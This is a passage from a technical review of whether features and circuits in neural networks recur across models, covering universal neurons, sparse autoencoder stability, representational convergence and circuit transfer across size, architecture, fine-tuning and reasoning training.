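Evidence for one version of the claim that different models learn the same features may provide little support for another. For example, if one network's activations were a rotated copy of another's, the two activation spaces would match perfectly, but the networks might share no neurons.

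### Universal neurons in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared individual neurons, the units inside the MLP blocks, across five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, so the similarity between them should be a rough upper limit for models that differ more.

They ran the GPT-2 medium networks on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated with it most. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation will be fairly high even by luck. They therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons in place of the neurons themselves. A neuron's score, averaged over the four other networks, was

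excess correlation = (best correlation with a neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture)

The mixtures contain roughly the same information as the neurons, so the score measures whether two networks divide that information among neurons in the same way.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this criterion. The share was almost the same in Pythia 160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, one to the token after a comma and another to medical text. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing.

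These results are evidence that some features recur across networks but most individual neurons do not. Another network may still carry the same information as the 95% to 99% of neurons that don't recur, but spread over many neurons.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked the same measure through training, using 5 million tokens. With the threshold at 0.5, the share of universal neurons in GPT-2 small rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three quarters. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. The five networks also appear to be the same ones that Gurnee and colleagues used, so the study examines those models more closely but does not replicate the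 finding on new ones.

Nandan and colleagues then ablated the neurons by setting their outputs to zero. They report that removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. If so, around 5% of the neurons account for nearly all of the MLP blocks' effect on the predictions. GPT-2 small fails at indirect object identification without its later MLP blocks, so that 5% would also have to account for the blocks' part in the task. The claim is surprising and needs an independent test before anyone relies on it to choose which neurons to study.

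### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are awkward to compare because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations from one part of a finished model. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf

where σ is a simple non-linear function. The list f is much longer than x. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping nearly every entry of f at zero, either by penalising non-zero entries or by keeping only the k largest. Each entry of f is then treated as one feature. Its row of W determines when it is active, and its column of V is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction.

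An autoencoder's features come in no particular order, so researchers must pair up the features of two autoencoders to compare them. If both autoencoders describe the same layer of the same model, researchers can compare the feature vectors directly using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Vectors from two different models have no common axes and often have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers run both models on the same text and pair features that are active on the same tokens.

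Two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features, which matters when comparing features across models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order but different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights (its row of W) and its decoder weights (its column of V) both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

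Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features looked meaningful. For instance, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the second autoencoder had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

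How many features recur depends on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller autoencoders that penalised non-zero entries, and found that over 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this type is more stable than the type that keeps only the k largest entries, and that longer training also increases the overlap.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) partly answers this problem. Across many models and designs, the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they lay in subspaces that recurred from seed to seed. Two autoencoders can split up the same region of activation space in different ways, just as two sets of axes at different angles can describe the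 same plane. Li and colleagues saw much the same thing in image classifiers.

The baseline for comparing features between models is therefore well below 100%. If two models had exactly the same features but their autoencoders matched only 42% of them because of different seeds, it would be wrong to attribute the remaining 58% to a difference between the models. A fair baseline is the match rate between two autoencoders trained on one model with different seeds, using the same design and matching rule.

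### Gemma 2 at two sizes

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used existing autoencoders to compare the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They followed the method of Lan and colleagues, pairing features by the correlation of their activity and then measuring how similarly the two sets of paired features were arranged. Lan and colleagues had compared models closer in size, such as Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M. Both studies found the closest match in the middle layers.

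One of their measures, SVCCA, drops the weakest directions in each space and then looks for directions in the two spaces that correlate. The highest score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Early layers scored around 0.35. When Son and colleagues paired the features at random, the average was at most 0.034. Another measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares the distances between all pairs of items in one space with the corresponding distances in the other. Its scores were also highest in the middle layers, but they reached only 0.22.

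The measures give different results for which layers correspond. The average correlation between paired features was highest between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one, but the SVCCA similarity between those layers was comparatively low. These results therefore don't determine which layer a researcher should use to repeat an intervention in the larger model.

Son and colleagues suggest that people could develop interpretability tools on the smaller model and use them "unchanged" on the larger one. This goes well beyond their evidence, which is that paired features in two models from one family are arranged far more similarly than random pairs. They didn't change any feature in either model, and didn't report how similar two autoencoders for the same model would be by the same measures.

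### Comparing whole representation spaces

One can also skip individual features and compare how two models arrange the same set of inputs. A simple measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of n inputs, find its k nearest neighbours in model X and its k nearest in model Y, and count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If four of the ten captions nearest to "a red bus in London" in one model are also among the ten nearest in a second model, that caption scores 0.4. Rotating either space doesn't change the score. For two unrelated spaces, the average score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

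Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure to argue for the strongest version of universality. They propose that networks trained on different data, for different objectives and even on different media are converging on one statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as models see only images and text produced by the real world. They give three reasons to expect convergence as models grow. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

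The main experiment used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Vision models were given only the pictures, and language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures the vision models represented as similar. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

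Several groups have since tested how much of this similarity is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more similar because of how similarity is measured. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give unrelated spaces a positive score that rises with the width of the models. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, repeated the whole search, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. This correction reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging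 on which items are close to each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry is converging.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the important distinction is between relations and distances. They connected all the items in each space by the shortest possible network of links and found that agreement on those links, which span the whole space, also grew with model size. Agreement on exact distances was much weaker. When they scored shared pairs of neighbours so that a pair lost about 60% of its credit for a 10% mismatch in distance, the overlap fell to 39% of its original value.

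The most serious challenge came from Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Among 1,024 pictures, the 10 nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, which may include anything vaguely similar. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million pictures and captions, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that at least part of this fall comes from the measure, since matching 10 neighbours is a stricter test in a bigger collection. Koepke and colleagues agree that the overlap is stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection, but argue that models with the same representation should pass the stricter test too. Pairs of models for the same medium scored much higher on it, between 0.35 and 0.62.

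When they measured ability with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, they also found that newer language models did not continue the original trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment with a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Alignment did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes which models appear best aligned.

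Most of this dispute concerns pictures and text. Comparisons between language models matter more for whether a finding about one holds for another, and they are more encouraging. Herbst and colleagues found a neighbour overlap of about 0.5 between Qwen3-8B and a language model built for text search, compared with at most 0.14 between Qwen3-8B and a vision model on the same data. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions for pictures within a single category, such as one breed of dog, and compared how the models ranked the similarities between captions. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families.

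The evidence that alignment grows with scale is weaker for language models, and it depends on what one compares. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the outputs of larger Pythia models agreed more across seeds. But GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, and the autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared fewer features than those for Pythia 160M, though the Llama autoencoders were also larger, which by itself reduces the overlap. These results give no good reason to assume that a particular feature found in a small model will be easier to find in a bigger one.

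### Different answers for what, where and how

Wilam (2026) argues in *What, Where, and How* that "are circuits universal?" combines several questions. The study compares two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. Programming languages have fixed grammars, so the study can use the same list of constructs for both models.

For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that use it and 50 in which the keyword appears in some other role, for example inside a comment. A neuron counted as active if its output was larger than 0.5 in size. If A is the set of neurons active for the construct and B the set active for the keyword elsewhere, the construct's score is

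concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

or the share of the neurons in A that don't respond to the keyword alone.

- What: the two models gave similar rankings of the constructs by this score, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.
- Where: the score peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both languages.
- How: for six Python constructs, including "import" and "break", the number of active neurons jumped in layers 2 and 3 of Qwen. In DeepSeek it stayed near zero until about layer 10 and then climbed steadily.

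Wilam concludes that models share the same content but don't all organise it the same way. This leads to the sensible advice that a researcher can reuse a list of concepts from one model in another but has to find the right layers again.

However, the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that the two models share content. The same constructs have many dedicated neurons in both models, but this doesn't show that the models represent any one construct in the same way. Wilam also reports that the score depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, which is a property of the programming language that both models would encounter. The method could partly explain the difference in layers, because a fixed cut-off of 0.5 selects more neurons wherever a model's activations are large. A comparison of only two models can't show what causes the differences between them.

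Wilam checked the neurons' effects by ablation only in Qwen and only for Python. Four of the seven constructs gave clear results and two gave marginal ones. For "break", ablating random neurons had a larger specific effect than ablating the neurons the method picked.

### Shared data, shared tokenizers and weak baselines

Models might learn the same features because developers train them on much the same text. Gurnee and colleagues deliberately used identical data, and both sizes of Gemma 2 come from one company. Some evidence suggests that identical data isn't necessary. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. The combined network still worked well when one classifier had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places.

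Huh and colleagues expect models to converge because their data come from the same world, so common data is part of their explanation. Common data also affects how far a finding transports to other models. If two models share a feature because both were trained on a lot of English web text, a third model also trained on a lot of such text may well have it too, but there is less reason to expect it in a model trained mainly on protein sequences. Training data would therefore be one of the differences to mark in a selection diagram.

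Researchers tend to compare models that share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because matching features token by token is simplest when both models split text the same way. Features for punctuation or single letters could then match without the models having any deeper similarity. When Son and colleagues removed such features, the highest average correlation rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.74, but many of the surrounding matches became weaker. The comparisons by Koepke and colleagues and by Herbst and colleagues include models from different families and don't depend on pairing individual tokens, so shared tokenizers can't explain all of the similarity between language models. They may still explain some of the matches between individual features.

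The concern about weak baselines is harder to dismiss. Son and colleagues found more similarity than between randomly paired features, but this shows only that the two models are related in some way. Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter baseline of random mixtures, which keep a layer's information and scramble only how neurons divide it up. Untrained networks are another useful baseline, because two models that read the same sentences will have some similarity before they learn anything. An upper baseline matters as much, and comparing autoencoders trained on the same model provides one. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had started every autoencoder in a widely used collection for Gemma 2 from the same seed, which probably explains some of the good matches that others had found between neighbouring layers.

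### Whether matched features have the same effect

Nearly all of these comparisons are correlational. They show that two features respond to the same inputs or that two spaces have a similar layout, which is evidence of association on Joshi and colleagues' causal ladder. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing, and suggests looking at how a model uses the structure in a task.

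Some experiments partly address this question. Nandan and colleagues showed that universal neurons matter as a group, but not that the two neurons in a matched pair do the same job. Joining the layers of two networks tests whether one can use the other's representation, but the joining layer is trained and can create some of the match. Koepke and colleagues also cite work in which networks remained functionally compatible although their internal representations were misaligned. Transferring a steering vector from one model to another is a more direct test because it changes the second model's behaviour.

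Suppose a feature for "this name is repeated" has a correlation of 0.9 between two models. Removing it lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points in the source model but only 5 in the target, where other components can also detect the repetition. The correlation would be 0.9 whether or not these effects differed. A matched feature gives the two models a shared variable, which the transport formulas need, but a selection node still points to the model's answer until there is evidence that the answer depends on that variable in the same way in both models.

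## Circuits compared across size, architecture and fine-tuning

Showing that a shared feature has the same effect in two models requires intervening in both. Several groups have compared circuits between models that differ in size, developer, architecture or later training. In addition to comparing circuit diagrams, the more informative studies test what the attention heads do or run one model's circuit inside another model.

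### Size

Tigges and colleagues traced the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit through Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task, and they left out the two largest models to save compute.) They used path patching to work out how Pythia 160M does the task, then made three measurements that they could repeat in the other models. Each measurement takes one point in the circuit and adds up how strongly the heads affect the answer through that point, ignoring signs:

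share = (total effect of heads of the expected kind) / (total effect of all heads)

| Point in the circuit | Heads of the expected kind | How a head qualifies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Name movers and copy-suppression heads | It scores above 10% on a test of copying or of copy suppression | Above 70% |
| Input to the name movers | S-inhibition heads | Removing its positional signal makes the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to "John", and lowers the logit difference | Generally above 50% |
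| Input to the S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads | It scores above average on a test of either behaviour | Generally above 50% |

Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is already likely to predict. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are an example.

Tigges and colleagues identified the heads separately in each model, so their results concern types of component, not specific head numbers. Name movers, copy-suppression heads and S-inhibition heads were active at every model size. The shares also stayed fairly stable through training, although individual heads changed function. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model kept performing the task.

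Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do. Larger models also tend to have more components in their circuits, with correlations ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 across four simple tasks. Tigges and colleagues found that more heads take on the same role in larger models, so ablating any one of them may well do less damage.

The thresholds are lenient. The copying threshold was 10%, while the name movers in GPT-2 small scored over 95%. A share of 50% also leaves half of the influence to heads that Tigges and colleagues could not classify. They acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but they applied the same ones throughout.

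More importantly for transport, a share doesn't determine the size of an effect. Suppose the heads at some point in the circuit have a total effect of 4 on the logit difference in one model and 2 in another, and S-inhibition heads account for 70% of it in both. Ablating them would reduce the logit difference by about 2.8 in the first model and 1.4 in the second. The study supports the claim that the larger Pythia models contain S-inhibition heads that matter, but it gives no formula for the size of their effect.

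Tigges and colleagues also note that their tasks are easy enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. All the models come from one family and have the same training data and nearly the same design, so the comparison tests the effect of size with almost everything else held fixed.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a much larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. It examined how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and in particular how the model gets from the right answer to the right letter. The study could not use a small model for comparison, because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter for only 26% of questions on a standard test, about what guessing would give, while Chinchilla did so for 68%. The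 smaller version did a little better, at 32%, when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it seemed able to identify some right answers but not their letters.

They found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) that together accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. When they copied the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly chose the letter that was right for the first question. In the clearest part of the circuit, some heads carry information from the text of the correct answer to the final position. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output. This resembles the end of the IOI circuit, where S-inhibition heads direct the name movers to the name they should copy, but only in general form.

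The explanation held up less well on new prompts. The correct letter heads seemed to pick out "the Nth item in a list", and three dimensions of their queries and keys were enough to reproduce their normal behaviour. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, those dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. When the numbers 1 to 4 replaced the letters, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla did poorly on that version of the task.

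The study shows that patching works on a 70-billion-parameter model. It can't show that a small model's circuit is also present at that size, because the smaller Chinchilla models don't do the task. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, rather than hard to learn. If so, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more of them might well have the circuit, and the apparent effect of size would be due to the training data.

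In Baeumel and colleagues' study of digit circuits, the same swaps worked about half as often in the larger Llama 3 model as in the smaller one. This and the Pythia results suggest that the kinds of parts in a circuit are more stable across model sizes than the effects of intervening on them.

### Model family

Models from different developers usually differ in data, tokenizer and design all at once. These differences can matter even when the models have the same kind of attention head. On the IOI task, for example, copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small because they lower the score of "Mary", the right answer. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help in Pythia. In Pythia, both names are already likely when the heads act, and the heads push down "John", the name that has appeared more often. Removing the heads' direct contribution would therefore raise the logit difference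 in GPT-2 small and lower it in Pythia, so a researcher who applied the finding from one model to the other would get the sign wrong.

This may be part of why Sun and Toneva found much less similarity on IOI between the GPT-2 and Pythia families than within either, though they didn't test that explanation.

Given a word from an ordered series, such as "Monday" or "January", a successor head favours the next one. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They multiplied together the weights on the path from a word, through the head, to the output, to see which words the head would favour if it attended only to that word. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the words in eight series, it favoured the next word over all others in the same series.

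This test can be repeated in any open model without choosing prompts, but it measures what a head can do, which may differ from what the model uses it for. Tigges and colleagues tracked successor heads during the training of Pythia models, which use them to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Late in training the heads' successor scores fell, but the models continued to do the task. The most detailed work by Gould and colleagues concerns one head in Pythia 1.4B. They found that it relies on ten features, one for each possible last digit of a number. For example, "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. They could edit the head's behaviour by adding and subtracting these features. This fits the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark later found in other models, since one of its circles repeats every 10. There is therefore good evidence that the parts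 recur across model families, but the interventional evidence comes mostly from one model.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extracted circuits for ten tasks in each of five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and three sizes of Qwen3). The tasks included sums written in digits or in words, spelling out a sum without solving it, and making a verb agree with its subject. Within each model, they ran the circuit for one task on the inputs of another to find out which tasks could use each other's circuits.

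Circuits generally didn't transfer between arithmetic and linguistic tasks. Circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words were similar, but circuits for solving a sum and for spelling it out were much less similar, even though the expressions were the same. A circuit's contents therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt.

Kisako and colleagues grouped the tasks separately for each model and compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. With two groups, the index averaged 0.63 over the ten pairs of models, but individual pairs ranged from 0.29 to 1. With four groups, the average was 0.45. They call this agreement reasonably high, and it is clearly above chance, but some pairs of models had considerably different groupings.

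The agreement is about which tasks have interchangeable circuits within a model. This could be true of the same tasks in two models even if the models' circuits had nothing in common, and Kisako and colleagues did not try to match a circuit in Qwen with one in Llama. Their result could help a researcher decide which tasks to treat as one. If circuits for sums in digits and in words are interchangeable in five models, there is some reason to expect the same in a sixth, but no reason to expect any particular intervention to have the same effect in that model.

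### Architecture

A different architecture may have no attention heads to compare. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called a state, in each layer. Before updating its state, a layer blends each token with the few before it, an operation called a convolution.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with Pythia 160M. The two have the same tokenizer and training data, which makes architecture the main difference between them. Individual neurons showed almost no correspondence, so Wang, Ge and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both models and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They also provided the upper baselines that many such comparisons lack:

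| Pythia 160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Itself, using an autoencoder with another seed | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

By this measure, changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens. More complex features matched less well, even between two Pythia models.

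Wang, Ge and colleagues then used path patching to study induction, in which a model predicts "B" after "A" because "A B" appeared earlier in the text. In a transformer, a previous-token head records at B that A came before it. When A appears again, an induction head uses that record to attend to B and copy it. In Mamba, patching the state in layer 17 damaged the prediction most. The convolution in that layer combines A and B, and the layer stores the pair in its state, where later tokens can retrieve it. The researchers conclude that both models use the same algorithm.

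Transformers store the pair at B, but Mamba stores it at the token after B. Mamba showed the same preference in a preliminary look at the IOI task, and the reason is unknown. A description such as "store each token with the one before it, then look it up" still fits both architectures, but a researcher who repeated a transformer experiment on Mamba by patching its state at B would be one token too early.

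Wang, Ge and colleagues compared the two circuits by inspection, as they acknowledge, and had no measure of how similar the circuits were. Induction is also one of the simplest things a language model does. It may have only a few good solutions, in which case models with different architectures would be likely to learn the same one. Wang, Ge and colleagues repeated the feature comparison on RWKV, another alternative to the transformer, with similar results, but they describe a circuit in detail only for Mamba.

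### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, called the base model, on new data. Because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, each of its attention heads naturally corresponds to the head in the same position in the base model. Researchers can therefore check whether a circuit found in the base model carries over by running the same components in the fine-tuned model.

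Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a task in which the model has to track what is in each of seven boxes. Given "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q...", it should complete "Box F contains the" with "apple". In the base model, Llama 7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that finds the object by its position in the list. Some heads work out the position of the right box, others pass it on, and a last group fetches the object at that position. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

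| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, adjusting a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, adjusting all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. Patching experiments showed that each group of heads also had the same function in every version. This is about as direct a test of transport as possible, and the finding held down to the individual heads.

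However, faithfulness makes the original circuit seem to explain more of the arithmetic models' performance than the accuracies do. Goat's accuracy is 16 points higher than the base model's, but the original 72 heads account for only 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original ones. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

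They also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model, Llama 7B. Doing this for the heads that fetch the object raised the base model's performance to the level of the fine-tuned models. The patch needed no translation between the models, as it would between separately trained ones, so fine-tuning must have left the format of these signals largely intact.

Llama 7B could already do the task fairly well before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the model more likely to reuse an existing circuit. They therefore chose mathematical tasks that the base models did badly, such as sums and least common multiples. They fine-tuned three models and extracted a circuit at each of several stages. The components in the circuit stayed much the same, but the proportion of connections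 that changed was two to three times as high as the proportion of components. They conclude that fine-tuning rewires a circuit rather than only adding to it.

That conclusion needs a baseline. When Bayat Makou and colleagues searched one model twice on the same kind of data, the two circuits shared only 39% of their connections. They used a different search method, but some of the change that Wang, Hu and colleagues saw may also have come from the search. Wang, Hu and colleagues did check that their circuits were more stable under altered data than those of an untrained network, which rules out pure noise but doesn't show how much the connections would vary without fine-tuning. The circuits from before fine-tuning are also hard to interpret, because the models were mostly getting the answers wrong at that stage. Most of these circuits were over 80% faithful, but faithfulness only measures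 whether a circuit matches the model.

The two studies are compatible. Fine-tuning may leave a working circuit in place but build new connections where there was no working circuit. If so, the lower the base model's accuracy on the task, the less a circuit found in it can be expected to explain the fine-tuned model.

### Reasoning training

Developers now put many models through heavier further training that teaches them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The two main methods are reinforcement learning (RL) and distillation. In RL, the model tries problems and training reinforces whatever led to right answers. In distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning written by another model, usually a stronger one.

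Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of the improvement a base model could achieve by steering alone:

1. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model behave that way.
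3. The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, they steered the base model with the vector for the category that the reasoning model was in.

They scored the result by the fraction of the gap it closed, (steered − base) / (reasoning − base). Over nine pairs of models, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by RL and 11% for distilled models. The fairest comparison is between three models that all started from Qwen2.5 32B:

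| Reasoning training | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Imitation, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation gives it new ones. The steering affected only 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs. In two of those pairs, they showed that the choice of steering vector mattered. Random vectors made the base model worse, and choosing the category at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap.

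The reasoning model still has to run alongside the base model and make every steering decision, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could solve the problems alone. It also doesn't show that the two models use the same circuits, because a vector can control a model through a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda found. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models may reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

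*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derived a direction for backtracking from the activations of a base model alone. Adding it to the reasoning model fine-tuned from that base model made the reasoning model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not have this effect. In a selection diagram, the two models would share the variable for this direction, and a selection node would mark the difference in its effect. An experiment on the base model would have suggested that the direction is unrelated to backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues could induce such behaviours in base models, but they trained their vectors specifically to change the base model's output.

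Circuit searches also show that distillation changes more than RL does. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found that distillation kept about two-thirds of the attention heads in the base model's circuit and added many new ones. RL added far fewer, and the set of added heads kept changing during training. Some of that turnover could again come from the search method.

Park and colleagues' ablations don't establish that the new heads cause the distilled models to reason. Removing them from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. In another model, which they themselves trained to imitate reasoning, removing about ten new heads brought the scores close to zero, but that model was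 even more sensitive to losing heads from the base model's circuit.

Experiments on outputs also suggest that RL draws heavily on what the base model can do. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring the model close to its RL-trained version. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which base models catch up with their RL-trained versions if both get enough attempts at each problem.

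*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a counterexample from a small artificial setting. A model trained on an invented grammar solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after RL it could solve them within 16 attempts. RL first strengthened simple steps that the model performed weakly, then combined them into procedures that the model had almost never produced before. Whether this happens in large models probably depends, as with ordinary fine-tuning, on how far the new tasks exceed what the base model can already do.

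### Which differences disturb a circuit most

The table ranks the differences from least to most disturbing, judged by how detailed a description of the circuit still fits both models.

| Difference | What has carried over | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The same heads doing the same jobs, on a task the base model could already do | Base circuits run unchanged in models fine-tuned on tasks the base model failed |
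| Reasoning training by RL | Behaviours that steering can bring out in the base model | A base model's circuit run unchanged in the RL-trained version |
| Size, within one family | The same kinds of heads, in different places and numbers | The IOI circuit above 2.8 billion parameters, harder tasks, and a rule for how effects change with size |
| Distillation of reasoning | About two-thirds of the heads in the circuit, with many new ones | Ablations on enough problems to show what the new heads do |
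| Model family | The same kinds of heads, sometimes with the opposite effect on the answer | The same intervention on matched circuits in several families |
| Architecture | The same steps, carried out by different parts | Any circuit more complicated than induction, and a measure of similarity |

The top and bottom of this ranking are more certain than the middle. Distillation is especially hard to place, because it keeps many of the original heads but seems to add behaviours that steering can't bring out in the base model.

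The order also depends on which tasks researchers chose. They tested fine-tuning on boxes, size on IOI and architecture on induction, so a difference may rank as mild only because its task was easy. Running the same task in all six comparisons would separate the effect of the difference from the effect of the task. The table also leaves out training data. The Pythia and Mamba comparisons deliberately kept the data the same, and the comparisons between families changed it along with other properties of the models, so none of them shows how much a circuit depends on training data.

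## Moving a steering vector from one model to another

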